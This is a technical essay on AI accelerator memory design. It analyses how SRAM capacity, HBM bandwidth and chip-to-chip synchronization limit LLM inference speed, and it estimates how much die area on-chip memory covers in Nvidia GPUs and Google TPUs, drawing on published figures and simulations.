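In decode, a model normally generates one token per user in each step. The chip processes a group of requests together, called a batch, and uses each weight once per user in the batch. It doesn't use that weight again until the next step, after it has read all the others. With 8-bit weights, each user adds 2 operations per byte to the intensity, so Rubin would need a batch of about 456 to reach the corner.

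Batching does not increase reuse of the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. As imec explains, each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of them at every step. Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues show in *SHIP*, a paper on Groq's SRAM-based inference chips, that the arithmetic intensity of the work on the cache stays the same at any batch size. This work also makes up a larger share of the total as batches and contexts grow.

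To run Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, the chip reads about 7.5 billion weights per step, based on the dimensions that imec lists. That is 7.5 gigabytes at one byte each. The KV cache has 65,536 numbers per token, so a single user with a context of 4,096 tokens adds 0.27 gigabytes, bringing the total to 7.77 gigabytes per step. Reading this at 19.2 terabytes per second takes 0.40 milliseconds, which gives about 2,470 tokens per second.

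With 32 users, each step reads 16.1 gigabytes and takes 0.84 milliseconds. Each user gets half the speed, but the chip produces 15 times as many tokens. This gain comes from reusing weights, and it is limited because every additional user adds 17.2 billion operations and 0.27 gigabytes to read. The average intensity therefore can't exceed 64 operations per byte. At this context length, Rubin would reach at most 7 percent of its peak, whatever the batch size.

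Suppose the chip keeps some weights in SRAM between steps. For a single user, 50 megabytes would hold 0.6 percent of the 7.77 gigabytes, and 400 megabytes would hold 5 percent, so eight times the SRAM would raise the speed by about 5 percent. With 32 users, the gain from 400 megabytes is only 2.5 percent. An ordinary cache might not achieve even this, because if it always discards the least recently used data, it will have discarded each weight before the chip needs it again. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, gives its decode chip HBM and concludes that larger caches "do not help much" with such streams of data.

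The benefit grows quickly once SRAM holds a large part of the data. If a chip reads a fraction f of the data from SRAM while reading the rest from HBM, speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), up to the limit set by the SRAM's own bandwidth. Operators can reach high values of f by splitting a model across many chips, so that each chip reads only its own part. The table shows this for Llama 3-8B with one user and 400 megabytes of SRAM per chip. It compares each group of chips with the same number of chips reading everything from HBM, and leaves out the time the chips spend communicating.

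| Chips sharing the model | Share of the data in SRAM | Highest possible gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 26 percent | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 51 percent | 2.1 times |
| 15 | 77 percent | 4.4 times |
| 20 | all | SRAM bandwidth ÷ HBM bandwidth |

With 50 megabytes per chip, it would take 156 chips to hold everything. A larger model, the version of Qwen3 with about 234 billion weights, would fill 585 chips of 400 megabytes each, even at one byte per weight and with no room for a KV cache.

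Groq's first-generation chips are at the far end of this curve and keep all weights and KV caches in SRAM. Bitar and colleagues report that the chips have more than ten times as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as GPUs, so they run efficiently with small batches and "the limiting factor shifts from bandwidth to capacity." A group of 72 chips, with a total of 16.56 gigabytes of SRAM, can hold one layer of the large Qwen3 model along with the KV caches of 1,380 users at 4,096 tokens each. All 94 layers would take nearly 6,800 chips.

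Even a chip that reads everything from HBM needs some SRAM to buffer incoming data. If a request takes 500 clock cycles at 2 gigahertz, or a quarter of a microsecond, then 4.8 megabytes are in transit at any moment at Rubin's bandwidth. This explains why extra SRAM sped up decode in the simulations in *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference*, but only until the chip could prefetch enough data to use its full DRAM bandwidth. The buffer has to grow in proportion to the bandwidth, so a designer who replaces SRAM with faster HBM has to use a little of the saved area for a larger buffer.

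### Bandwidth, capacity and synchronization together

Spreading a model over many chips also adds delay, because the chips have to exchange results before they can continue. In *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam presents Liminal, an analytical model of inference from 2025 that includes this delay. Liminal estimates the time for each layer from the number of operations, the bytes to load and the number of exchanges between chips, together with the hardware's arithmetic speed, bandwidth and communication delay. Its estimates for existing systems were off by 7.6 percent on average.

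By Liminal's estimate, eight GPUs with HBM3 memory can generate 80 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 3-405B, a model with about 402 billion weights. With 128 GPUs, the speed rises to 780 tokens per second, so 16 times the hardware makes the model just under 10 times as fast. Synchronization accounts for most of the shortfall. At 4 terabytes per second each, 128 GPUs need 0.79 milliseconds to read 402 gigabytes of weights, but each token takes 1.28 milliseconds. If the chips synchronize twice in each of the model's 126 layers, the remaining half a millisecond would come to about 2 microseconds per synchronization.

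Faster memory can't shorten that half millisecond. Infinite bandwidth would make this system only 2.6 times as fast, consistent with Sankaralingam's finding that more bandwidth can double or triple performance before synchronization dominates. The same delay reduces the benefit of putting a model entirely in SRAM, because that requires even more chips. Groq's design therefore depends on fast links, and each hop between its chips takes only 300 nanoseconds.

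Memory capacity is a separate limit from bandwidth. Liminal reports that Llama 3-405B needs 375 gigabytes for one user with a context of about 4,000 tokens, and 1,382 gigabytes for 32 users with 128,000 tokens each. Holding the larger amount would take more than 3,400 chips with 400 megabytes of SRAM each. Between the same two workloads, Kimi K2, a larger model with a more compact KV cache, goes from 965 to only 1,103 gigabytes. Model design can therefore change the demand for memory by a far larger factor than SRAM density could plausibly increase.

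### Assumptions behind the bounds

Hong and Kung's bound applies to the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, which uses n³ multiplications. Methods that need fewer multiplications have different bounds. The proof assumes two levels of memory and a program that always keeps the most useful numbers on the chip. Real caches do this less well, and a similar bound applies at each level of a GPU's memory, so enough HBM bandwidth doesn't guarantee enough bandwidth between the L2 cache and the cores.

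The bound also covers only one multiplication at a time. Programs often combine several steps so that intermediate results stay on the chip. For attention in prefill, this avoids writing out a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. In such cases, on-chip memory can save more traffic than the square-root law implies.

The decode figures assume one new token per user per step and a completely separate KV cache for each user, but neither assumption always holds. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which uses each weight several times per fetch. Users whose prompts begin with the same text can share that part of the KV cache. Both techniques reduce the bandwidth needed per token without adding SRAM.

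The roofline is an upper limit because it assumes that the chip moves data at full bandwidth while it computes, with no other delays. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested this assumption for single-user decode on NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre GPU. With 16-bit weights, a step took 62.3 milliseconds, close to the minimum that the memory traffic allows. Compressing the weights to 4 bits should have cut this to about 16 milliseconds, but one common software package took 59.4 milliseconds and another took 45.2. Only a third package, with code tuned to that generation of GPU, came close, at 17.4 milliseconds.

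## How much memory GPUs and TPUs carry, and how much of the die it covers

The extra cost of flat SRAM depends on how much of the die the memory covers. Chipmakers publish the capacity of most on-chip memories but seldom the area of the blocks that contain them, so the SRAM share of a GPU is usually an estimate. The capacities are informative in themselves, because they show that designers using the same manufacturing process can choose very different amounts of memory. (Chipmakers count on-chip memory in units of 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, and "megabyte" has that meaning in the SRAM figures below.)

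### Nvidia's GPUs

Each core of an Nvidia GPU, called a streaming multiprocessor, has four partitions with a register file each. *Nvidia's B200*, a set of measurements by the processor-testing website Chips and Cheese, reports that Nvidia has used 64-kilobyte register files since 2012. Each core therefore has 256 kilobytes of registers. It also has a pool of SRAM that serves partly as L1 cache and partly as a scratchpad that Nvidia calls shared memory.

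The B200 added a third kind, tensor memory, which works like a register file that only the matrix units can use. It holds another 256 kilobytes per core.

| GPU | Process | Die area (mm²) | Registers per core (KB) | L1 and shared memory per core (KB) | Tensor memory per core (KB) | L2 cache (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 | 28 nm | 398 | 256 | 120 | none | 2 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 | 256 | – | none | 40 |
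| H100 | N5 family | 814 | 256 | 256 | none | 50 |
| B200 | N5 family | two dies, up to 850 each | 256 | 256 | 256 | 126 |
| Rubin | N3 family | two dies, up to 850 each | at least 256 | at least 328 | 288 | – |

The figures for the GTX 980, an older graphics card, come from *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (Prajapati, Rajopadhye and colleagues, 2017). *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists the A100's registers, L2 cache and die area. The H100's die area is from Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory*, and NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* confirms the B200's cache sizes. Dashes mark the A100's L1 memory and Rubin's L2 cache, and the totals below leave out both. NVIDIA describes Rubin's L2 cache only as large.

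*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) is the source for Rubin's figures. Its sentence on tensor memory reverses the old and new totals, but the number of columns rose from 512 to 576, so 288 kilobytes is the new size. A Rubin core can set aside up to 328 kilobytes as shared memory, compared with 228 on the B200. Rubin also runs programs written for the B200, so its register file is very unlikely to be smaller.

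Arithmetic throughput grew faster than on-chip memory from the A100 to the B200. An A100 core performs 1,024 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, based on the chip's peak of 312 teraflops across 108 cores at 1,410 megahertz. A B200 core performs 4,096. Registers and tensor memory together doubled in size per core, so their capacity fell from 256 to 128 bytes for each multiplication per cycle. The L2 cache more than tripled in size, but its capacity fell from 379 to 218 bytes on the same measure.

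Rubin continues in this direction. Its cores do twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per cycle as the B200's, but they have only an eighth more tensor memory and at least 28 percent more L1 and shared memory. Each core therefore has 44 percent less tensor memory, and up to 36 percent less L1 and shared memory, per unit of 8-bit arithmetic.

AMD divides its memory differently. According to Chips and Cheese, the MI300X has a 256-megabyte last-level cache behind L2 caches of 4 megabytes each. Its L1 caches are smaller and slower than Nvidia's. AMD's data-centre GPUs had 128 kilobytes of registers per partition several years before Nvidia reached that figure with tensor memory. The MI300X consists of twelve dies, so its total capacity can't be compared with the area of any one die.

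### Why GPUs need large register files

The A100 has 27 megabytes of registers, 108 times as much as the quarter of a megabyte in Google's TPU v4. The two chips entered service in the same year, are made on 7-nanometre processes, and have similar arithmetic capacity. TPU v4 has 131,072 multipliers, arranged in eight matrix units of 128 by 128, while the A100's cores together perform 110,592 multiplications per cycle.

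Jouppi and colleagues attribute the A100's large register file to multithreading. A GPU core runs many threads, which are copies of the same program working on different data. When one group of threads has to wait for memory, the core switches to another group whose data is ready. To switch from one cycle to the next, the core must keep the registers of all the waiting threads in place, because copying them out and back would take too long.

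Suppose a group of 32 threads can compute for 16 cycles before it needs data from HBM, and the data takes 500 cycles to arrive. The core then needs about 32 groups, or 1,024 threads, to stay busy. If each thread uses 64 registers of 4 bytes, the threads need 256 kilobytes, the whole register file of one core. If each thread needs more registers, fewer threads fit, and the core is more likely to run out of work.

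TPU v4 has two cores and runs one thread on each. The compiler schedules copies from HBM ahead of time, so data waits in VMEM and CMEM instead of registers. A TPU therefore still needs a lot of SRAM, but the SRAM can be in large, simple blocks.

A register file takes more area per bit than a scratchpad because the arithmetic units read and write it so often. Each multiply-and-add reads three numbers and writes one. Chips and Cheese explain that tensor memory needs to supply only one row and accept one row per cycle, because one of the two matrices always comes from shared memory, and that it needs no wires to the ordinary arithmetic units. They think adding it was probably easier than enlarging the regular register file. Tensor memory also adds register capacity with less surrounding circuitry, which matters when SRAM cells no longer shrink.

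### TPUs from the first generation to the eighth

TPU v1, which Google began using in 2015, had 28 megabytes of on-chip memory. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a 24-megabyte Unified Buffer for intermediate results and 4 megabytes of accumulators for running sums. The designers used the roofline model to size the accumulators. The chip needed about 1,350 operations per byte of weights to reach peak performance. The designers rounded this up to 2,048 rows of sums, then doubled it so that the compiler could use one half while the other was busy.

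On-chip memory in TPUs grew slowly at first, then jumped from 37 megabytes in TPU v3 (2018) to 170 in TPU v4 (2020). The TPU v4 total includes 128 megabytes of CMEM, which TPU v3 lacked. Peak speed rose from 123 to 275 teraflops, so memory per teraflop roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.62 megabytes. TPU v5e, a smaller chip, has nearly the same ratio as TPU v4, with 128 megabytes of VMEM and about 200 teraflops.

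Google's eighth generation consists of two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists 128 megabytes of on-chip SRAM for 8t and 384 for 8i, with peak 4-bit speeds of 12.6 and 10.1 petaflops. That is 0.010 and 0.038 megabytes per teraflop. Part of the fall since TPU v4 in 2020 comes from the number format, because a megabyte holds four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Measured by how many numbers the memory can hold, 8t still has only a fifteenth as much per unit of arithmetic as TPU v4, and 8i has about a quarter, even though Google tripled the SRAM on 8i for inference.

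### Same process, different amounts of memory

The next table divides capacity by die area. Google publishes only upper limits for its die areas, so the TPU densities are minimums. The H100 and B200 figures are for complete dies, including the cores that Nvidia switches off in the finished product. The K80 is the Nvidia GPU that Google compared with TPU v1, and the MK2 is a processor without HBM from the British company Graphcore.

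| Chip | Process | SRAM (MB) | Die area (mm²) | SRAM per mm² (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80, one die | 28 nm | 8 | 561 | 15 |
| GTX 980 | 28 nm | 7.9 | 398 | 20 |
| TPU v1 | 28 nm | 28 | at most 331 | at least 87 |
| TPU v3 | 16 nm | 37 | under 700 | over 54 |
| TPU v4 | 7 nm | 170 | under 600 | over 290 |
| A100, without L1 | 7 nm | 67 | 826 | 83 |
| Graphcore MK2 | 7 nm | 901 | 832 | 1,109 |
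| H100, full die | N5 family | 132 | 814 | 166 |
| B200, one full die | N5 family | 123 | up to 850 | at least 148 |

Memory per square millimetre varies more between designs than between nodes. On 28 nanometres, TPU v1 had about six times as much per square millimetre as the K80. On 7 nanometres, Graphcore's chip had more than nine times as much as the A100, even if the A100's L1 memory adds another 27 megabytes. If TPU v3's die was anywhere near 700 square millimetres, the chip had less memory per square millimetre than the minimum for TPU v1, despite its newer process.

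Between TPU v3 and v4, Google moved from a 16-nanometre process to a 7-nanometre one, which Jouppi and colleagues credit with making room for twice as many matrix multipliers. Total memory grew by a factor of 4.6, on what was probably a smaller die. Nvidia used the same class of process for the A100 but gave it far less memory per unit of area, so the new process allowed the increase in TPU memory but did not require it.

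The H100 and the B200 are made on the same class of process. The L2 cache grew from 50 megabytes on the H100 to 126 on the B200, mostly because the B200 has two dies, each with 63 megabytes. Each B200 die also has 80 cores, with 768 kilobytes per core including tensor memory. These add 60 megabytes, for a total of 123 per die, slightly less than the 132 on the H100 die. Building fewer, more powerful cores let Nvidia enlarge the L2 and add tensor memory without increasing the density of memory on the die.

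Rubin is the first of these GPUs on a process whose SRAM cell is no smaller than its predecessor's. It has 224 cores, against 148 active cores on the B200, and like the B200 it uses two dies at the reticle limit. Across the whole GPU, L1, shared and tensor memory rose from 74 megabytes to at least 135, about 80 percent more. Since the cell barely changed, these memories must take up more silicon than before unless Nvidia packed them much better. If a memory block takes up four times the area of its cells, the increase is about 43 square millimetres, or 2.5 percent of two full-size dies. Nvidia could have made room for this by limiting the L2 cache, so we can't tell from this increase alone whether memory as a whole covers a larger share of Rubin than of the B200.

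### Two floorplans from Google

Google has published floorplans of two TPUs that show how much of the die memory covers. On TPU v1, data buffers take up 37 percent of the die, arithmetic 30 percent, external connections 10 percent and control 2 percent. The Unified Buffer alone covers almost a third of the die, and the matrix unit a quarter. Jouppi and colleagues say they made the buffer 24 megabytes partly to line it up with the matrix unit on the die, and partly to simplify the compiler, because the project had only 15 months from start to deployment.

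The other floorplan is of TPU v4i, the inference chip that Google developed alongside TPU v4. *TPUv4/4i*, a blog post with long extracts from Google's paper on the chip, reproduces the caption, which gives the die area as less than 400 square millimetres and CMEM's share of it as 28 percent. This is the 28 percent used above as a high estimate of the SRAM share, although it leaves out VMEM and several smaller memories.

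Google chose 128 megabytes because more memory would not have improved performance enough to justify a larger chip. Its engineers knew by then that SRAM was improving much more slowly than logic, which they called relatively "free". McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, quotes their estimate that SRAM at 7 nanometres was about five times less dense than ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have made it. Ideal scaling would have increased density by a factor of 86, or (65/7)², so the actual gain was about 17.

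TPU v4 has the same 128 megabytes of CMEM on a die of up to 600 square millimetres. If both dies are close to their published limits, CMEM covers about 19 percent of the TPU v4 die. At the same density, all 170 megabytes of its SRAM would cover 25 percent, so a share of roughly a quarter is plausible for a large TPU of that generation.

### An estimate for the H100

No comparable public figure exists for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, but the H100's can be estimated from its memory capacity. Its full die, called GH100, has about 132 megabytes of registers, L1 memory and L2 cache, or 1.11 billion bits. At 0.021 µm² per bit, the size of TSMC's high-density cell from N5 onwards, the cells would take up 23 square millimetres, or 3 percent of the die's 814 square millimetres.

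Complete SRAM macros would need somewhat more area. At the 32 megabits per square millimetre TSMC quotes for N5, 132 megabytes take up 33 square millimetres, or 4 percent of the die. But a memory block on a real chip also has wiring, switches that let many units read at once, control circuits and gaps between banks, and its designers may have chosen larger and faster cells.

On TPU v1's floorplan, the data buffers cover at most 122 square millimetres. Prajapati and colleagues give a cell size of 0.127 to 0.155 µm² for TSMC's 28-nanometre process, so the cells for the buffers' 28 megabytes need 30 to 36 square millimetres. The buffers are therefore at most 3.4 to 4.1 times as large as their cells, depending on the cell size.

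On TPU v4i, CMEM covers at most 112 square millimetres, or 0.104 µm² per bit. That is at most five times the area of one SRAM cell, because a cell on the chip's 7-nanometre process can't be smaller than one on N5.

With a ratio of 4, the memory blocks on GH100 cover 93 square millimetres, or 11 percent of the die. This is the low estimate used in the cost calculations above. A ratio of 3.4 gives 10 percent, and a ratio of 5 gives 14 percent. The same method gives about 10 percent for one B200 die.

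The true share could be larger for several reasons. The estimate uses TSMC's smallest cell, while a GPU's fastest memories probably use larger ones. The 132 megabytes leave out instruction caches, the records of which data each cache holds, and the extra bits for correcting errors. If the chip protects every 64 bits with 8 check bits, as is common, the check bits alone increase the number of bits stored by an eighth. A GPU also has thousands of small register banks, which need more supporting circuitry per bit than a TPU's large scratchpads.

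Other errors would make these estimates too high. Google's figures for block area are upper limits, so the real blocks may be smaller. Graphcore's chip shows that designers can pack SRAM much more tightly than in TPU v4i. At TPU v4i's 0.104 µm² per bit, the Graphcore chip's 901 megabytes would cover 95 percent of its die, leaving almost no room for its 1,472 cores and external connections. If memory covers half of that die, each bit takes up 0.055 µm². At that density, the H100's memory would cover 7 to 8 percent of its die.

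The cost formula assumes that none of the estimated SRAM area shrinks. The cells don't, but many of the wires, switches and control circuits around them do, at least in part. If only 33 of the 93 square millimetres kept their size on the move from N5 to N3E, the lack of SRAM scaling would make the die 2 percent more expensive instead of 6. The real increase is probably between the two. The 28 percent for TPU v4i also includes such circuits, and it comes from a 7-nanometre die, while the formula uses the share on N5.

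### What die photographs add

Enthusiasts photograph the bare silicon of GPUs and label the parts they recognise. Tom's Hardware published such a picture of GB202, the 762-square-millimetre die in Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card. The L2 cache runs through the middle of the die in chunks of 2 megabytes, with twelve clusters of cores around it. The labels show where each part is but not its area.

Prajapati and colleagues measured the areas on the GTX 980 by counting pixels in a photograph. They wanted a formula that would predict a GPU's area from its number of cores and the sizes of its memories, so that they could search for better designs. They used CACTI, a program that estimates the size of memory circuits, to model each kind of memory at several capacities, and fitted a straight line to the results for each. Then they checked the lines against the areas measured on the photograph.

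The table applies their lines to the whole GTX 980 and compares the results with the area of the cells alone.

| Memory in the GTX 980 | Capacity (MB) | Modelled area (mm²) | Multiple of the cell area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 4 | 22 | 4 to 5 |
| Shared memory | 1.5 | 26 | 13 to 16 |
| L1 cache | 0.375 | 62 | 128 to 156 |
| L2 cache | 2 | 98 | 38 to 46 |

Together these memories would cover 208 square millimetres, just over half of the die. The formula also predicted the area of the Titan X, a larger GPU of the same family, to within 2 percent (589 square millimetres against an actual 601). That seems to support an SRAM share far higher than 11 percent.

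However, the individual figures are hard to believe. The modelled L1 cache has sixteen separate ports for reading and writing, which enlarge every cell, and it can store any piece of data in any position, which requires a lot of comparison circuitry. The region that Prajapati and colleagues identified as the L2 cache measured 105 square millimetres on the photograph, 40 to 50 times the area of the memory cells needed for 2 megabytes, so it almost certainly contains other circuits. The researchers call their labelling a "best effort" and warn that Nvidia obscures its die pictures, which are sometimes not to scale. They also say that the 2 percent error is not significant, because they fitted the formula to one die and tested it on only one other.

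If the GTX 980's average ratio of block area to cell area applied to GH100, memory would cover at least 470 of its 814 square millimetres. That would leave too little room for everything else on a chip built mainly for arithmetic. The register ratio, between 4 and 5, is the most useful figure because it comes from a simulation of a plausible design, with two read ports and one write port, and is close to what the TPU floorplans show.

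### Whether the share is growing

WikiChip Fuse's example of a rising SRAM share assumes that the designer keeps the same amount of memory when moving to a new process. Designers can change that amount, and the trend in real chips is less clear.

The best evidence for a rise in SRAM's share comes from transistor counts, which Google and Nvidia do publish. At six transistors per bit, memory accounts for 19 percent of TPU v3's 10 billion transistors and 39 percent of TPU v4's 22 billion. The share doubled in one generation, although this was before the SRAM cell stopped shrinking. Memory accounts for only 6 percent of the A100's 54 billion transistors, excluding its L1 memory, and 77 percent of the 59 billion in Graphcore's chip. On older processes, SRAM's share of the area is lower than its share of the transistors, because it holds more transistors per square millimetre than logic does.

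According to NVIDIA's *Ada Tuning Guide*, the AD102 graphics die has 96 megabytes of L2 cache, 16 times as much as its predecessor, GA102. No single step in manufacturing has made SRAM 16 times denser, so the cache must take up a larger share of the die than it did in GA102. If the cache block is again 4 times the area of its memory cells, this cache alone would cover 68 square millimetres, or 11 percent of AD102. The L2 cache in the H100, a data-centre chip made with the same family of processes, would cover about 4 percent of its die.

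The estimated share of the die covered by memory hardly changes across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. If the A100's memory is as dense as TPU v4i's, its registers and L2 cache cover 7 percent of the die. Including L1 memory would raise this to 10 percent if each A100 core had as much as an H100 core. The share is about 11 percent for the H100 and about 10 percent for a B200 die, and the uncertainty in each figure is larger than the differences between them. Nvidia has kept the share roughly level by increasing arithmetic capacity faster than memory.

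The eighth-generation TPUs could differ more in the share of the die that memory covers. If memory blocks take up four times the combined area of their cells, the 128 megabytes on TPU 8t would cover 90 square millimetres and the 384 megabytes on TPU 8i about 270. If each chip were a single die at the reticle limit, memory would cover 11 percent of TPU 8t and 32 percent of TPU 8i. These estimates depend little on which process from N5 to N2 Google used, because the SRAM cell has stayed at about 0.021 µm² across them.

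The growing SRAM share in AI chips is therefore inferred from capacities and cell sizes rather than measured. The two published floorplans that give memory shares are of chips made before the stall, and the shares cover different kinds of memory. All data buffers together take up 37 percent of the 28-nanometre TPU v1, while CMEM alone takes up 28 percent of the 7-nanometre TPU v4i. Measuring the trend would require floorplans of several successive chips from N5 onwards. TechInsights, which takes chips apart and analyses them, sells one such floorplan analysis, *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process*, which could replace the 11 percent estimate with a measured figure.

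## Experiments: what happens to speed and energy when on-chip memory changes

Running the same chip with less on-chip memory is the most direct way to measure that memory's effect. Google's engineers did this with TPU v4 by switching off CMEM, the 128-megabyte scratchpad that its two cores share, and changing nothing else about the chip, so any difference is due to the memory alone. Switching CMEM on raises the on-chip memory available to the cores from 32 to 160 megabytes, not counting 10 megabytes in a separate unit for recommendation models. Jouppi and colleagues report that, on average across Google's production applications, the chip runs 1.18 times as fast with CMEM on and does 1.24 times as much work per watt.

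Together, the two ratios mean that with CMEM the chip runs faster on about 5 percent less power and uses 19 percent less energy for a given task. It saves energy because it reads less from HBM, which Google's engineers, in extracts reproduced in *TPUv4/4i*, call the slowest and least energy-efficient memory. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) reports a 22 percent reduction in power. That figure is much closer to the 19 percent energy saving than to the 5 percent power saving, so "power" there probably refers to energy per task.

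RNN1, a recurrent neural network, gained far more than the other applications, running about twice as fast with CMEM. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and uses the same weights at every step. RNN1 has few weights, so they can stay in CMEM between steps. Its batches are also small, so without CMEM the chip would do little computation for each fetch from HBM. If the 1.18 is a geometric mean of the eight applications that Google used to compare TPU generations, the other seven gained about 9 percent on average.

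Recurrent networks have since almost disappeared from Google's workload. They took up 29 percent of the time on its inference TPUs in February 2020, but only 2 percent of training time on TPU v4 in October 2022. The comparison leaves out large language models, which took up 31 percent by then, because Jouppi and colleagues measured every application against TPU v3 and had no optimized version of their language models for that chip. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's workloads, though it is good evidence about those of 2020.

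The designers of TPU v4i chose 128 megabytes of CMEM, which they called the "knee of the curve" of performance against memory size. That curve also depends on the applications used to measure it. In early 2020, TPU v4i ran recurrent networks, recommendation models, image recognition and BERT, a language model with a few hundred million weights. None of these has to store a long conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the size of a KV cache. For Llama 3-8B with 16-bit numbers, the result is 128 kilobytes per token, so all of CMEM would hold just 1,024 tokens for one user.

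Even for the older applications, it isn't clear that CMEM was worth its die area. If it covers 19 percent of the TPU v4 die, as estimated above, it makes the die 23 percent larger than it would otherwise be, for an 18 percent gain in speed. Under Agarwal and Levy's rule for multicore chips, Google should have left it out, but the rule counts only die area. CMEM also lowers the electricity bill, and a faster TPU makes better use of its HBM and network. The test can't show how much faster the chip would have been with more arithmetic circuits in place of CMEM.

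### Simulated GPUs with larger and smaller buffers

Nvidia doesn't sell the same GPU with two sizes of L2 cache, so most of the evidence on GPUs comes from simulation. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompass, a program that estimates how fast a chip would run a language model and how large the chip would be. It models a global buffer that all cores share (the L2 cache on an Nvidia GPU) and a local buffer in each core (the L1 cache), and searches for the fastest way to split the work into tiles and schedule them. Its estimates of inference time on real A100s and TPU v3s were off by 4.1 percent on average.

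The published version, *LLMCompass* (2024), varied the buffers of an A100. The test workload was one layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with eight prompts of 2,048 tokens each and the work divided among four GPUs.

| Change in memory | Gain in prefill speed | Increase in die area |
|---|---|---|
| Local buffer from 64 to 192 KB per core | 18.0 percent | 5.8 percent |
| Local buffer from 192 to 1,024 KB per core | 0.2 percent | 28.8 percent |
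| Global buffer from 10 to 40 MB | 11.8 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Global buffer from 40 to 80 MB | 0.01 percent | 11.7 percent |

Larger on-chip buffers barely sped up decode. Enlarging the local buffer from 64 to 1,024 kilobytes made it 0.5 percent faster, and enlarging the global buffer from 10 to 80 megabytes made it 0.7 percent faster. Memory bandwidth had a much greater effect. Raising it from 0.8 to 2 terabytes per second made decode 1.88 times as fast, and raising it further to 3.2 terabytes per second added another 26 percent. Prefill gained only 3.5 percent from the increase from 2 to 3.2 terabytes per second.

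In prefill, the gains stop at 192 kilobytes and 40 megabytes, which are the A100's actual sizes. To multiply two blocks of 128 by 128 numbers, a core stores both blocks and their product in local memory, and each takes up 32 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The core needs the same space again so that the next blocks can arrive while it computes, which brings the total to 192 kilobytes. Blocks of this size are large enough to keep the A100's matrix units fully busy. Units that do more multiplications per cycle need larger blocks, and therefore more local memory. A B200 core does four times as many 16-bit multiplications per cycle as an A100 core, so 192 kilobytes would probably be too little for it.

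The global figure is harder to explain from theory. By the square-root law, 10 megabytes should already be ample for an A100, but increasing it to 40 megabytes still helped. This is probably because the simulated GPU has to supply 108 cores at once and reserve space for incoming blocks.

The simulated areas are probably too high. They imply about 0.3 µm² per bit, while CMEM on TPU v4i, also a 7-nanometre chip, takes up at most 0.104 µm² per bit. At TPU v4i's density, enlarging the global buffer from 10 to 40 megabytes would add about 3.5 percent to the die instead of 9.6, which is worthwhile for 11.8 percent more prefill speed. Going from 40 to 80 megabytes would add 4 percent and still have no benefit.

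Zhang and colleagues also simulated a GPU with half the cores and half the SRAM of a full A100 die, but the same HBM. The die shrank from 826 to 478 square millimetres. Decode was as fast as on the full die, but prefill took 1.82 times as long. Over a range of prompt and answer lengths, the smaller chip kept 95.3 percent of the original's performance, falling to 80 percent for long prompts with short answers. By their estimate, performance per dollar of silicon and memory rose by only 6 percent, because the HBM, which costs several times as much as the die, was unchanged.

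These simulations cover only inference. Training probably responds to buffer size much as prefill does, because it consists largely of the same big matrix multiplications.

### Energy, and why a small buffer and a large one can both be right

SRAM uses power even when idle, because its transistors leak current. In *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined a modified LLMCompass with a model of this leakage and the energy used per access. Their simulated chip has 108 cores and a 40-megabyte global buffer. They varied the local buffer from 16 kilobytes to 1 megabyte per core and the clock from 200 to 1,400 megahertz.

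The experiments compared designs by energy-delay product, which is the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes, so lower is better. The best designs had local buffers of only 32 to 64 kilobytes and ran at 1,200 to 1,400 megahertz. Beyond 32 kilobytes, larger buffers saved less and less time, while their leakage kept growing and their longer internal wires made each access take more energy. A fast clock helped prefill because the chip finished sooner and leaked for less time.

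When Atmer and colleagues quadrupled the memory bandwidth, the best local buffer size for decode grew from 32 to 128 kilobytes. A designer who uses faster HBM to make up for scarce SRAM may therefore also want more SRAM next to the cores.

There are two reasons to doubt the case for such small buffers. Atmer and colleagues modelled a 45-nanometre process, several generations older than anything in a current GPU, and leakage has changed since then. Their result also fits poorly with the 18 percent speedup that LLMCompass found between 64 and 192 kilobytes. The energy-delay product equals power multiplied by the square of the time, so with an 18 percent speedup, power could rise by up to 39 percent without making the product worse. The larger local buffers would add only 29 percent to the chip's total SRAM. Either the speedup was smaller in the newer simulation, or power grew faster than SRAM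 capacity.

The model also leaves out the energy of off-chip memory. This matters less for a local buffer, which mainly saves trips to the L2 cache. The A100's L2 can deliver 5,120 bytes per clock cycle, 3.6 times as much as its HBM. When each core works on blocks of 128 by 128 numbers, all 108 cores together need about 3,460 bytes per cycle, which the L2 can supply. With blocks of 64 by 64, they would need 6,910, so some would have to wait. Once the blocks are large enough for the L2 to keep up, enlarging the local buffer saves little more. It also takes a lot of memory, because the designer has to add every kilobyte 108 times, and neighbouring cores often hold copies of the same data.

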